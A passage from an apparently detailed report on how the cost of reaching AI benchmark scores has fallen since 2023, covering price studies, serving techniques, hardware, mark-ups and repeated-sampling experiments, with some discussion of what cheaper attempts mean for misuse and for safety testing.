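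Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have improved if spending had stayed the same. Holding cost fixed removes about half of the best-value models' progress on GPQA Diamond, but less than a fifth on the other two tests. Part of the progress on GPQA Diamond therefore came with higher spending, and people on small budgets saw less improvement.

Record results don't always get more expensive, however. MirrorCode, a 2026 benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, tests whether models can rebuild entire programs without seeing the source code. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, but Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1. A single run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600. On a smaller task, Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit for $251, work that the researchers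 thought would take an engineer two to 17 weeks.

### Thirteenfold a year

In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published *The Plunging Price of Thought*, which covers a longer period than the earlier studies. At each date, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score, counting the tokens it used as well as their price. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an account of the report on a Portuguese technology site, lists its five benchmarks:

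- GPQA Diamond, the science exam
- OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems
- FrontierMath, tiers 1 to 3, a set of harder and more advanced maths problems
- Chess Puzzles
- Mystery Game Puzzles

The data for all five begin in 2023. On average, the cost of a fixed score fell 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. Roodman and Bye report in their summary that it fell 39% to 43% a quarter on the two sets of game puzzles (a factor of seven to ten a year) and 50% to 52% on maths (a factor of 16 to 19). They say coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021.

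The rate also depends on how long ago models first reached a score. At first the cost falls 66% a quarter, which would be 75-fold a year if it continued. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the log rate slows evenly between those two points, a new capability becomes about 37 times cheaper in its first year and nine times cheaper in its second, or roughly 350 times cheaper over the two years.

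Roodman and Bye suggest that a company offering a new level of performance can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Pplware notes that the study did not test this explanation. The slowdown is an average over the five benchmarks and is clear in only three of them.

Costs also did not fall smoothly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes steep drops on GPQA Diamond separated by long periods when costs stayed flat. On FrontierMath, costs barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then fell sharply in the middle of 2026. The average fall of 47% a quarter is therefore a poor guide to the cost of reaching any one score in three months.

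| Study | Score or test | Period | Fall in a year | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erol and colleagues | MATH-500 | May 2024 to February 2025 | 24-fold | 3.2 |
| Erol and colleagues | AIME 2024 | May 2024 to February 2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.2 |
| WeirdML analysis | Coding tasks, all levels | 2023 to 2025 | 65-fold | 4.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | GPQA Diamond | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3-fold | 1.7 |
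| Gundlach and colleagues | Mock AIME | April 2024 to November 2025 | 11.7-fold | 2.5 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Average of five benchmarks | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold | 2.6 |
| Emberson and Roodman | A newly reached score | 2023 to 2026 | 75-fold | 4.3 |
| Emberson and Roodman | A score two years old | 2023 to 2026 | 4.7-fold | 1.5 |

The WeirdML estimate, which leans heavily on recently reached levels, is close to Emberson and Roodman's rate for new scores. Gundlach and colleagues' range of five to ten times a year mixes new and old scores and lies between the rates for the two. (Zhu's index per completed task could not establish any fall, but it left out most of the cheapest models.)

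### From 30 cents to a twenty-fifth of a cent

Roodman and Bye illustrate the fall with the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. They write that OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025 and that reaching this score then cost $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 a question, a fall they put at 725-fold.

The 75% is corrected for guessing, which would score 25% on its own on this exam. A raw score of 81.25% is three-quarters of the way from 25% to 100%, so it becomes 75%.

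The starting date appears to be wrong. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model, on 31 January 2025 and o3 on 16 April. The price of 30 cents fits o3 better. At o3's launch price of $40 per million output tokens, 30 cents bought about 7,500 tokens, a plausible amount of reasoning for one hard question. At o3-mini's price of $4.40, it would have bought about 68,000. If the model was o3, the fall took about two and a half months less than the summary implies.

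The end of the comparison has a different problem, which is that the price of GPT-5.6 Luna changed. Luna was already on sale when Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results for the GPT-5.6 family on 9 July. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for Luna, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, which implies earlier prices of $1 and $6.

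The $0.0004 figure almost certainly uses the lower prices. Assuming a question takes 250 input tokens, $0.0004 would also cover about 300 output tokens at those prices, or a paragraph or two of working, but only 27 at the launch prices. The same answers would cost about $0.002 a question at the launch prices, and the total decline would be 145-fold instead of 725-fold.

Both corrections change the yearly rate:

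| Start of the comparison | Luna at its launch price, 9 July 2026 | Luna after the cut, 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | About 30-fold a year | About 80-fold a year |
| 16 April 2025 | About 60-fold a year | About 170-fold a year |

All four rates are well above the thirteenfold average, as expected for a score that was new in early 2025. If the fall slows evenly as described above, the cost of reaching a new score drops about 136-fold in 18 months. The drop to Luna's launch price matches that almost exactly, and the later price cut makes the total drop about five times as large as in a typical case.

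In a less dramatic comparison, OpenAI's announcement puts Luna's cost per task at about 6% of what comparable performance cost a year earlier, a 17-fold fall. OpenAI chose the comparison itself and had a strong incentive to pick a flattering one.

### Will longer answers keep costs high?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, has argued that the way companies now improve their models creates a lasting expense. Jean-Stanislas Denain summarized and replied to the argument in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

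Ord's argument is about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. He thinks its main benefit is teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which users must pay for to get that benefit. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users. If training costs $100 million and people use the model a billion times, each use has to recover 10 cents, or 1 cent if they use it ten billion times. But a task that takes $5 worth of tokens costs $5 however many people use the model.

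Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, matching the larger gain would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning compute.

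Denain agrees that hard tasks often need more steps and that the first users of a new capability may pay a lot, but he doubts that costs stay high. Ord compared the cost of running models on METR's tasks, but he included only models that were among the best when they came out. His comparison therefore can't show how cheaply later models do the same tasks.

On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million when set to reason briefly. At $14 per million tokens, GPT-5.2's output cost about $70. Denain puts the overall saving at roughly threefold, which implies that o4-mini's run cost around $200, or less than $5 per million tokens. GPT-5.2's tokens therefore cost about three times as much as o4-mini's, so a study of token prices alone would have missed the saving.

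A threefold fall in cost over eight months is about fivefold a year, at the low end of the five to ten times that Denain considers typical. At the high end, a job that cost $50,000 when it first became possible would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

Denain also thinks the evidence on reinforcement learning is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and a better training method can make the line much steeper. In a much smaller-scale experiment he cites, one method had more than twice the slope of another.

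Other evidence suggests that more training can reduce the cost of using a model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that models trained with roughly a tenth as much computation as others needed about ten times as many tokens to reach the same score on a test of reasoning over long documents.

Ord's point applies mostly to buyers who always want the newest capability, while Denain's applies mostly to those who can wait. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that record results have become more expensive supports Ord. But a small group that wants a dangerous capability may be willing to wait, so for misuse the falling cost matters more than the price at launch.

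### How far benchmarks exaggerate the fall

Training on test questions, or on problems much like them, can exaggerate the fall in cost per task just as it can for token prices. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports, for example, that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in 2026 after an audit found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for that benchmark was already too uncertain to establish a fall, and the audit weakens it further.

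In Emberson and Roodman's data, costs fell more slowly on the benchmarks with random elements, which are harder to train for, according to Tom's Hardware. If targeted training caused the whole difference between the games and the maths tests, a better estimate of the fall in cost would be roughly seven to ten times a year instead of thirteen. But the cost of the maths tests may also have fallen because companies worked hard on mathematical reasoning in general. Costs also fell quickly on WeirdML, whose tasks are so unusual that developers probably had little reason to train for them.

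Denain calls Epoch AI's 2025 study of token prices "probably … unusually vulnerable" to contamination and to developers' efforts to raise their scores, and he prefers not to rely on its figures. He estimates that costs fall by a factor of five to ten a year, much less than the study's median of 50.

How researchers run a test can also change which model counts as cheapest. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an experiment in which one model's score on GPQA Diamond varied from 74% to 80% with the test settings. The hosting company mattered more, with the open-weight model GLM-4.6 scoring about 80% on some hosts and below 40% on others. Gundlach and colleagues took their scores from Epoch AI's tests and their prices from the cheapest host, so buyers may not have been able to get some of those scores at those prices.

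The cost of real work may be falling more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on OpenAI's and Google's own use of AI, that models handle much shorter tasks in practice than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. His argument is about ability, not price, but if he is right, a model that reaches an old score at a hundredth of the cost may not reduce the cost of last year's real work by as much.

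### Small models outside the test

Many of the cheapest models are distilled, meaning they are small models trained on the outputs of a stronger one. Denain warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. He also thinks models below a certain size probably can't carry out long tasks well, however good their training. If so, the cost of completing long tasks might stop falling sooner than the cost of answering exam questions.

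Whether a small model's brittleness cancels its saving depends on how much a failure costs. Two models with the same test score might perform very differently on a real job, where the large one costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, while the small one costs 1 cent and succeeds 2% of the time. Each success would then cost an average of $2.50 with the large model and 50 cents with the small one, so the brittle model would still cost a fifth as much.

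That assumes checking is free. *HYPE-EDIT-1* allows 28 cents for a person to look quickly at a picture. If every attempt needs a check at that price, a success costs $3.20 with the large model and $14.50 with the small one. Cheap models therefore help much more where software can check the result than where a person or a laboratory has to.

A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary makes a similar point about ordinary business. Finished work includes retries, checks and someone's approval, and the reader expects the cost of all that to fall much more slowly than thirteenfold a year.

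### Who gets the lower price

Cost frontiers assume a buyer who switches to a cheaper model as soon as one appears. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that real users don't do this and so save less. Tom's Hardware gives some reasons: people know their current tools, and a new provider may have bugs, weak privacy or prices that soon change.

These obstacles matter less to someone with a single expensive goal. An attacker who plans to make 100,000 attempts can save a lot by switching to a cheaper model and has no company systems to adapt. But finding the right model may be harder, because no public price list ranks models by how well they perform a particular crime. The attacker would have to pay for trials or guess from scores on related tests.

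Another objection is that AI companies lose money, so prices may be falling partly because investors are willing to cover the losses. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that a lower price for a benchmark score doesn't prove that the score costs less to produce. It also cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of training the leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A company might earn enough to cover the cost of running a model but not the cost of training it.

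Subsidies could explain a sudden price cut, but hardly a long trend. A steady subsidy doesn't change how fast prices fall, because a company that always charges half its costs cuts its prices exactly as fast as its costs fall. At thirteenfold a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. If costs hadn't fallen over that time, a company that started by charging what it cost to run its models would end up recovering less than 0.05% of that cost.

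The cut to Luna's price is harder to interpret. OpenAI attributes it to years of efficiency improvements. It gives figures for two recent gains, a 20% fall in the cost of serving a model and a rise of more than 15% in the efficiency of generating tokens. Together these would lower costs by about 30%, far less than the 80% price cut. Earlier gains may explain the rest, or OpenAI may have accepted a thinner margin. Competition was strong, and PYMNTS reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks.

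Open-weight models offer a better check, because many companies can host the same model and none can charge far above cost for long. Among best-value models, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year for open-weight models and 5.3-fold for all models. On the mock AIME, it fell 4.7-fold for open-weight models and 11.7-fold for all models. Changes in profit margins may therefore account for more of the fall on that test, although the intervals overlap. If the makers of closed models raised their prices again, buyers could still use open-weight models to get any score those models can reach.

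## Why the cost falls, and what could slow it

A price can fall because the seller accepts a thinner margin or because the work takes fewer resources. Margins can shrink only so far, while technical savings may continue for years, so a forecast depends on how much of the fall comes from each. One way to separate the causes is to write the cost of a task as a product of four factors:

> cost per task = tokens per task × computation per token × hardware cost per unit of computation × mark-up

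Computation per token here means the time a token takes on a given chip, including time spent waiting for data from memory. Savings from better or cheaper chips count under the hardware factor. The mark-up is the price divided by the provider's cost of running the model, so a mark-up below 1 means the provider sells at a loss.

Because the factors multiply, modest savings on each can produce a large saving overall. Suppose a new model needs half as many tokens and a third of the computation per token, hardware gets 30% cheaper, and the mark-up drops from 2 to 1.5. The task then costs about an eleventh of what it did. One factor can also rise while another falls. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 saved money by giving shorter answers, but its more expensive tokens offset part of that saving.

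### Fewer tokens per task

Developers can train models to reason more briefly. In his reply to Ord for Epoch AI, Denain gives the example of Anthropic, which made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. He also mentions evidence that models can do more and more reasoning in a single forward pass, the run through the network that produces each token, so a problem that once needed a long written chain of steps might need only a short one. Denain warns that this gain may depend on larger models, in which case each token would cost more.

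Users also affect the number of tokens, because they can set how hard many models reason. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, compared fifteen combinations of model and effort setting in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Six were poor buys, meaning another combination did better for no more money or equally well for less. These six included every setting of Terra, the middle model.

### Less computation per token

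A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. For every token, the chip does one multiplication and one addition with each weight in use. Halving the number of weights in use therefore roughly halves the arithmetic and also reduces the data the chip must fetch from memory.

A small model usually does worse than a large one, but developers can make up some of the difference by training it on more text. This raises the one-time cost of training, but each later use costs less because the model is smaller. Distillation can make up more of the difference by training the small model to imitate a stronger model's chains of reasoning.

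Another approach is to keep a large model but use only part of it for each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through a few of them. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, so computing with its weights takes about 64 billion operations per token instead of two trillion. All trillion parameters must still fit in memory. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 mixture-of-experts models were often the best value among open-weight models at higher scores on GPQA Diamond, while ordinary models were cheaper at the lowest scores. They suspect that experts stop being useful below a certain size.

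Developers can also store each weight less precisely. A trillion weights take up two terabytes at 16 bits each and half a terabyte at 4 bits. Rounding can reduce accuracy, but the chip moves a quarter as much data, and recent chips do low-precision arithmetic faster.

The remaining savings come from how a provider serves the model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. To write one token, the rack has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds. Batching handles many requests together so that they share each reading. In Epoch AI's idealised model, a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens takes up about 9.2 milliseconds of the rack's time if 100 requests run together, and 1.5 milliseconds if 870 do. Beyond 870, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and bigger batches only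 make each user wait longer.

A provider can also save time by reading some prompts while writing answers to others, because reading mostly occupies the processors and writing mostly occupies the memory. With 870 requests, this takes about 40% less time than doing the two tasks one after the other.

With caching, a model stores its intermediate results for text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. A provider can also keep these results between requests, which helps most with agents, because an agent sends nearly the same long history at every step. In AgentX, a test of chips on long coding sessions (Quilici et al., 2026), more than 95% of the input comes from the cache.

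Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those that match its own choices. Epoch AI estimates that this triples writing speed at a given batch size but doesn't speed up prompt reading, so a rack's total output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2. It also stops helping once arithmetic is the bottleneck, so its savings don't fully multiply with those from large batches.

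Real systems fall short of these figures. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs, the estimated output of a rack dropped by more than a third.

### Cheaper hardware

Hardware has improved more slowly than models have. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. That alone would lower the cost of a task by about a third each year. Nearly all of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

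These figures may understate the gain for agents, whose long histories put heavy demands on memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) applied it to every AI chip sold so far and found that world capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

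According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, the figures compare the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and the 90% interval for agents is 4.2 to 5.1. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. On that measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s, the best chips of Nvidia's previous generation.

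Most of the 4.6-fold growth came from selling more chips, which doesn't by itself make a task cheaper. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 leaves about 1.8-fold growth from chips better suited to agents. If a dollar also bought 1.49 times as much arithmetic, it bought roughly 2.6 times as much capacity for agents. This estimate is crude because the two figures cover different periods and sets of chips.

A gain of that size may not recur soon. Epoch AI estimates that the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, will bring a gain of only 2.2 times per chip. The index also measures potential output, and in Epoch AI's test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted amount. Nvidia advertises much larger gains, including "up to 30x" the output per megawatt for Vera Rubin over the GB300. That figure is for a service that generates 160 tokens a second for each user, several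 times faster than most chatbots. The gain should be smaller for buyers who accept slower output to get the cheapest tokens.

### Mark-ups and the price war of 2026

Providers don't publish their mark-up on each model. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI charges twice what it costs to run its GPT models, a 50% gross margin, and that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. If so, competition could halve the price of GPT models once, but after that their price could fall only as fast as the cost of running them.

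In June 2026 Semafor described AI's "first price war". Anthropic's new Fable model cost roughly 50 times as much per token as V4, an open-weight model from DeepSeek, and some customers were saving up to 95% by using expensive models only for complex tasks. OpenAI was considering price cuts, and at the end of July it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its budget model, by 80%.

Luna was already cheap for what it could do before its price was cut. At launch it cost a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Kaliaperumal compared the two models on 23 tests from OpenAI's launch material. Luna did better on nine, including seven of the ten that covered agents and professional work. The cut then lowered Luna's price per token by another factor of five, to a twenty-fifth of GPT-5.5's.

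At a normal margin, the 30% saving implied by OpenAI's own figures would not cover Luna's 80% price cut. If running Luna had cost half its launch price, the saving would lower that cost to about 35% of the launch price, but OpenAI now charges 20%. To break even at the new price, OpenAI would have needed a launch margin of at least 71% or larger savings than it described. Either is possible, but it is also possible that OpenAI is selling Luna at a loss.

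### How much comes from better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure the technical part of the fall separately. They used the prices of open-weight models because competition between hosts should keep those prices near cost. For the best-value open-weight models, prices fell by a factor of 4.6 to 4.7 a year. They then divided this by the improvement in hardware, using an earlier study's finding that the cost of a given amount of computing power fell 30% a year, a factor of 1.43.

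What remains is a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense. It covers both shorter answers and less computation per token, including the effects of better training data and distillation. Comparing open-weight models with all models gives a rough figure for mark-ups:

| Test | Total yearly fall | Better algorithms (90% interval) | Cheaper hardware | Lower mark-ups |
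|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) | 1.43-fold | 1.15-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) | 1.43-fold | 2.5-fold |

The two tests give similar estimates of the effect of algorithms, but the result is not very firm. The intervals are wide, and they leave out any uncertainty in the hardware figure. If hosts of open-weight models trimmed their margins, some of the threefold fall is due to competition rather than algorithms. The result holds only for the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the same calculation gives 1.9-fold a year on the mock AIME and 0.85-fold on GPQA Diamond, which would be a slight rise in cost. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming at speed or at skills these tests don't measure.

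They also call their result similar to a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency that other researchers measured after controlling for hardware. But that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it was only about 1.8-fold a year.

An earlier LessWrong forum post by the same team, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, shows how much the estimate depends on the method. They used the prices that hosts were charging in mid-2025 for older and newer models. All the models were running on current hardware, so improvements in chips could not affect the trend. Within bands of scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the price of the cheapest open-weight model fell between 7-fold and 28-fold a year, averaging about 12-fold. A regression on all the open-weight models gave a fall of only 3- to 4-fold a year. Prices for input tokens fell almost twice as fast as prices for output tokens. The slower fall in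 output prices matters for heavy sampling, in which many long answers may share one short prompt.

*Densing law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2025) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters that a reference series of models would need to match its performance, divided by the number it has. A model with 2 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 4. The paper found that the highest density among open-weight models doubled about every 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score would fall about elevenfold a year.

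That is close to the 12-fold average in the LessWrong post and well above threefold. Both high figures are based on the best model at each date and leave out the length of answers. Model size is also just one part of the cost. The threefold estimate is therefore the better guide to the cost of a whole test run, although it might be too low for someone who always finds the best small model.

If mark-ups don't change, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and a 1.43-fold gain from hardware together cut the cost about 4.3-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman's rate for scores that models first reached two years earlier is close to this, at 4.7-fold. The match may be a coincidence, but it would be expected if mark-ups shrink at first, which speeds up the early fall, and then stop shrinking. Shrinking mark-ups can't be the only reason that the cost of newly reached scores falls faster, since Gundlach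 and colleagues found a steeper fall at higher scores among open-weight models too.

### What could slow the fall

Models may reach a size below which they can't shrink without losing capability. If long tasks need at least 30 billion active parameters (an invented figure), each token would take at least about 60 billion operations, and further savings would have to come from shorter answers, more efficient serving or cheaper chips. Some abilities already seem harder to provide cheaply than others. In Kaliaperumal's comparison, Luna scored 41.3% on a test of recall from long documents, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%.

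Investors might also stop covering providers' losses. If a provider has been charging half of what it costs to run a model, ending the subsidy would double the price once. The price would return to its earlier level in about three months if prices fell thirteenfold a year, or about six months if they fell 4.3-fold. Even if the provider had been charging a tenth of its costs, this would take only 11 to 19 months.

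A shortage of chips could last longer. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second running a model like Kimi K2.6, and that demand at current prices was perhaps 200 million to 4 billion. But capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so demand would roughly triple relative to capacity each year. Epoch AI therefore expected tokens from large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models. Anthropic had already reduced what users could do at peak hours.

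Epoch AI acknowledges that the demand figures are weak. They rest partly on reports of token use at Google, Apple and Meta, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the models were. OpenAI cut Luna's price two months later, so scarcity was evidently not yet pushing up the price of small models. But demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

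A shortage of memory chips would raise the cost of long tasks, such as those agents do, more than the cost of short questions. With Kimi K2.6, the intermediate results for 8,000 tokens of text take up about 280 megabytes of memory, and those for 128,000 tokens take up about 4.5 gigabytes. This is part of the reason the world's capacity is 40 times lower at the longer length.

Electricity is a small part of the price of a token. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second when requests are short. If the rack draws 120 kilowatts, each token takes 0.3 joules, and a million tokens use less than a cent's worth of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At one-fortieth of that speed, a million tokens would use about 33 cents' worth, compared with the $4 Moonshot charged. Even doubling electricity prices would add little to the price, but a power shortage could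 stop companies from switching on the chips they have bought, which would make computation scarcer.

### Who gets each saving

A group that rents chips to run an open-weight model benefits from most of the technical savings. It can download a model that is already small, distilled or stored at low precision, and better chips make a given amount of computation cheaper to rent. But it has to wait for open-weight developers to catch up with the best closed models, which Epoch AI expected to take less than a year.

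A group that wants to make 100,000 attempts at one problem can use the same serving techniques as a large provider with thousands of users, because the attempts can fill its batches and share one cached prompt. The group doesn't need a whole rack, since three of the 72 chips have enough memory for Kimi K2.6's weights, though with little room left for the attempts. It does need the skill to run the system well. Even in the test runs that Epoch AI used, the chips achieved only about 30% of their rated memory speed, and a beginner would probably do worse.

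Price cuts on closed models help only the customers of those models. OpenAI's cut to Luna did not lower costs for someone renting chips to run Kimi, and a subsidy from OpenAI's investors wouldn't either. But a group that relies on open-weight models also has no such discount to lose. Its main economic risk is a shortage of chips, because it would have to bid against the large companies for the same hardware.

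## Experiments on repeated sampling: what many attempts buy

Someone who can afford 100,000 attempts at a problem still needs to know how much they would help. Since 2024, researchers have measured this mostly on maths and programming, where software can check the answers. Models kept solving more problems as the number of attempts rose into the thousands, but the extra successes were useful only when there was a way to identify them.

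### Coverage

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Coverage, also called pass@k, is the chance of at least one success:

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

To reach 95% coverage, a model with a success rate of 1% per attempt needs 299 attempts, and a model with a rate of 20% needs 14. When the success rate *p* is small, the number of attempts needed is about 3/*p*.

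Now suppose the weaker model costs $1 an attempt and the better one costs 20 cents. The budget for 95% coverage falls from $299 to $2.80, or about 107-fold. The cheaper attempts account for a factor of 5 and the higher success rate for a factor of 21. A better model can therefore cut the bill twice, and anyone who watches only the price of an attempt will miss the larger cut. (A user who checks each answer and stops at the first success pays less, an average of $100 with the weaker model and $1 with the better one.)

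Coverage on a whole test is the average of pass@k over its problems. Researchers can't observe *p* directly, so they run many attempts, count the correct ones, and calculate how often a random draw of *k* attempts would include at least one. If two of ten attempts are correct, a draw of three misses both 47% of the time, so the estimate of pass@3 is 53%.

### Large Language Monkeys

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on five sets of problems. GSM8K has grade-school maths word problems, and MATH has harder ones. MiniF2F-MATH has maths problems written in Lean, a formal language that lets software check proofs. CodeContests has competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite has 300 faults reported in real software.

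Brown and colleagues ran two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, 10,000 times on each problem in the first four sets. On SWE-bench Lite, they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open-weight model, and stopped at 250 attempts because each was a long exchange with programming tools.

DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Some very weak models gained even more in relative terms. Google's Gemma-2B, for example, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

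Brown and colleagues also compared a few attempts by the cheap DeepSeek model with one attempt by each of two stronger models, all using the same scaffold:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Cost per attempt | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 0.72 cents | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 13 cents | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 17 cents | 26.7% | $51 |

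In 2024, then, a buyer could do better than one attempt by a leading model for less than a third of the price. Going far beyond five attempts was much worse value. At 0.72 cents each, 250 attempts at every issue would cost $540. The first five attempts solved about 89 issues at 12 cents per issue, and the other 245 solved about 79 more at $6.70 per issue. Stopping work on each issue after the first success would reduce the total, but later successes would still cost far more than early ones.

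With the same amount of computation, the small Llama model always covered more problems than the large one on the three maths sets, but the large one almost always did better on CodeContests.

The 56% figure is also generous because it counts an issue as solved if any of the 250 attempts passes the benchmark's own tests. Someone fixing a new bug would first need tests that show whether a fix works.

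### Why coverage of a whole test rises slowly

On any one problem, repeated failure soon becomes unlikely. With *p* at 1%, the chance of no success is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Coverage of a whole test approaches 100% much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that it often follows a power law, which can be written as

> −log(coverage) ≈ *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the test. When coverage is high, the left side nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides that share by the same number.

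Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slow rise to differences in difficulty. Take an invented test on which the model has a 10% success rate on half the problems, 1% on a quarter, 0.1% on an eighth, and so on. Ten times as many attempts will mostly finish off the next group of problems and leave about half of the remainder:

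| Attempts per problem | Chance of no success on one problem with *p* = 1% | Share of the whole test unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 16% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 8% |

After *k* attempts, most of the unsolved problems are those with *p* below about 1/*k*. How fast coverage rises therefore depends on how many very hard problems the test has. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law with exponent *b* appears exactly when the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). They found this pattern in Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia, a family of small models, on 128 MATH problems.

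A power law for a whole test can mislead someone who cares about a single task. An attacker with one target has only one value of *p*, and either succeeds fairly soon after 1/*p* attempts or runs out of money first.

### What a long run of failures shows

All eight Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data included too little code.

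If a model fails a problem 10,000 times, *p* is probably below 0.03%, since a model with a higher success rate would have had at least a 95% chance of solving it by then. The failures don't prove that *p* is zero, but a task can be too expensive even when *p* is above zero. If a model succeeds once in a billion attempts and each attempt costs 1 cent, each success would cost $10 million on average, a hundred times the small group's budget.

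The same arithmetic makes it expensive to show that a model is safe. Suppose a tester wants to show with 95% confidence that a dangerous task costs more than $100,000 per success. If each attempt costs $1, *p* must be below one in 100,000, and showing this by repetition alone takes about 300,000 failures in a row. The test therefore costs about $300,000, three times the amount the tester wants to rule out.

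Extrapolation may require less computation. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the success rates of all the problems on a test and used it to predict coverage for more attempts. On artificial data, this matched the accuracy of the usual method with 100 to 10,000 times less computation. But the approach assumes that problems no attempt has solved follow the same pattern as the rest, and a dangerous task might not.

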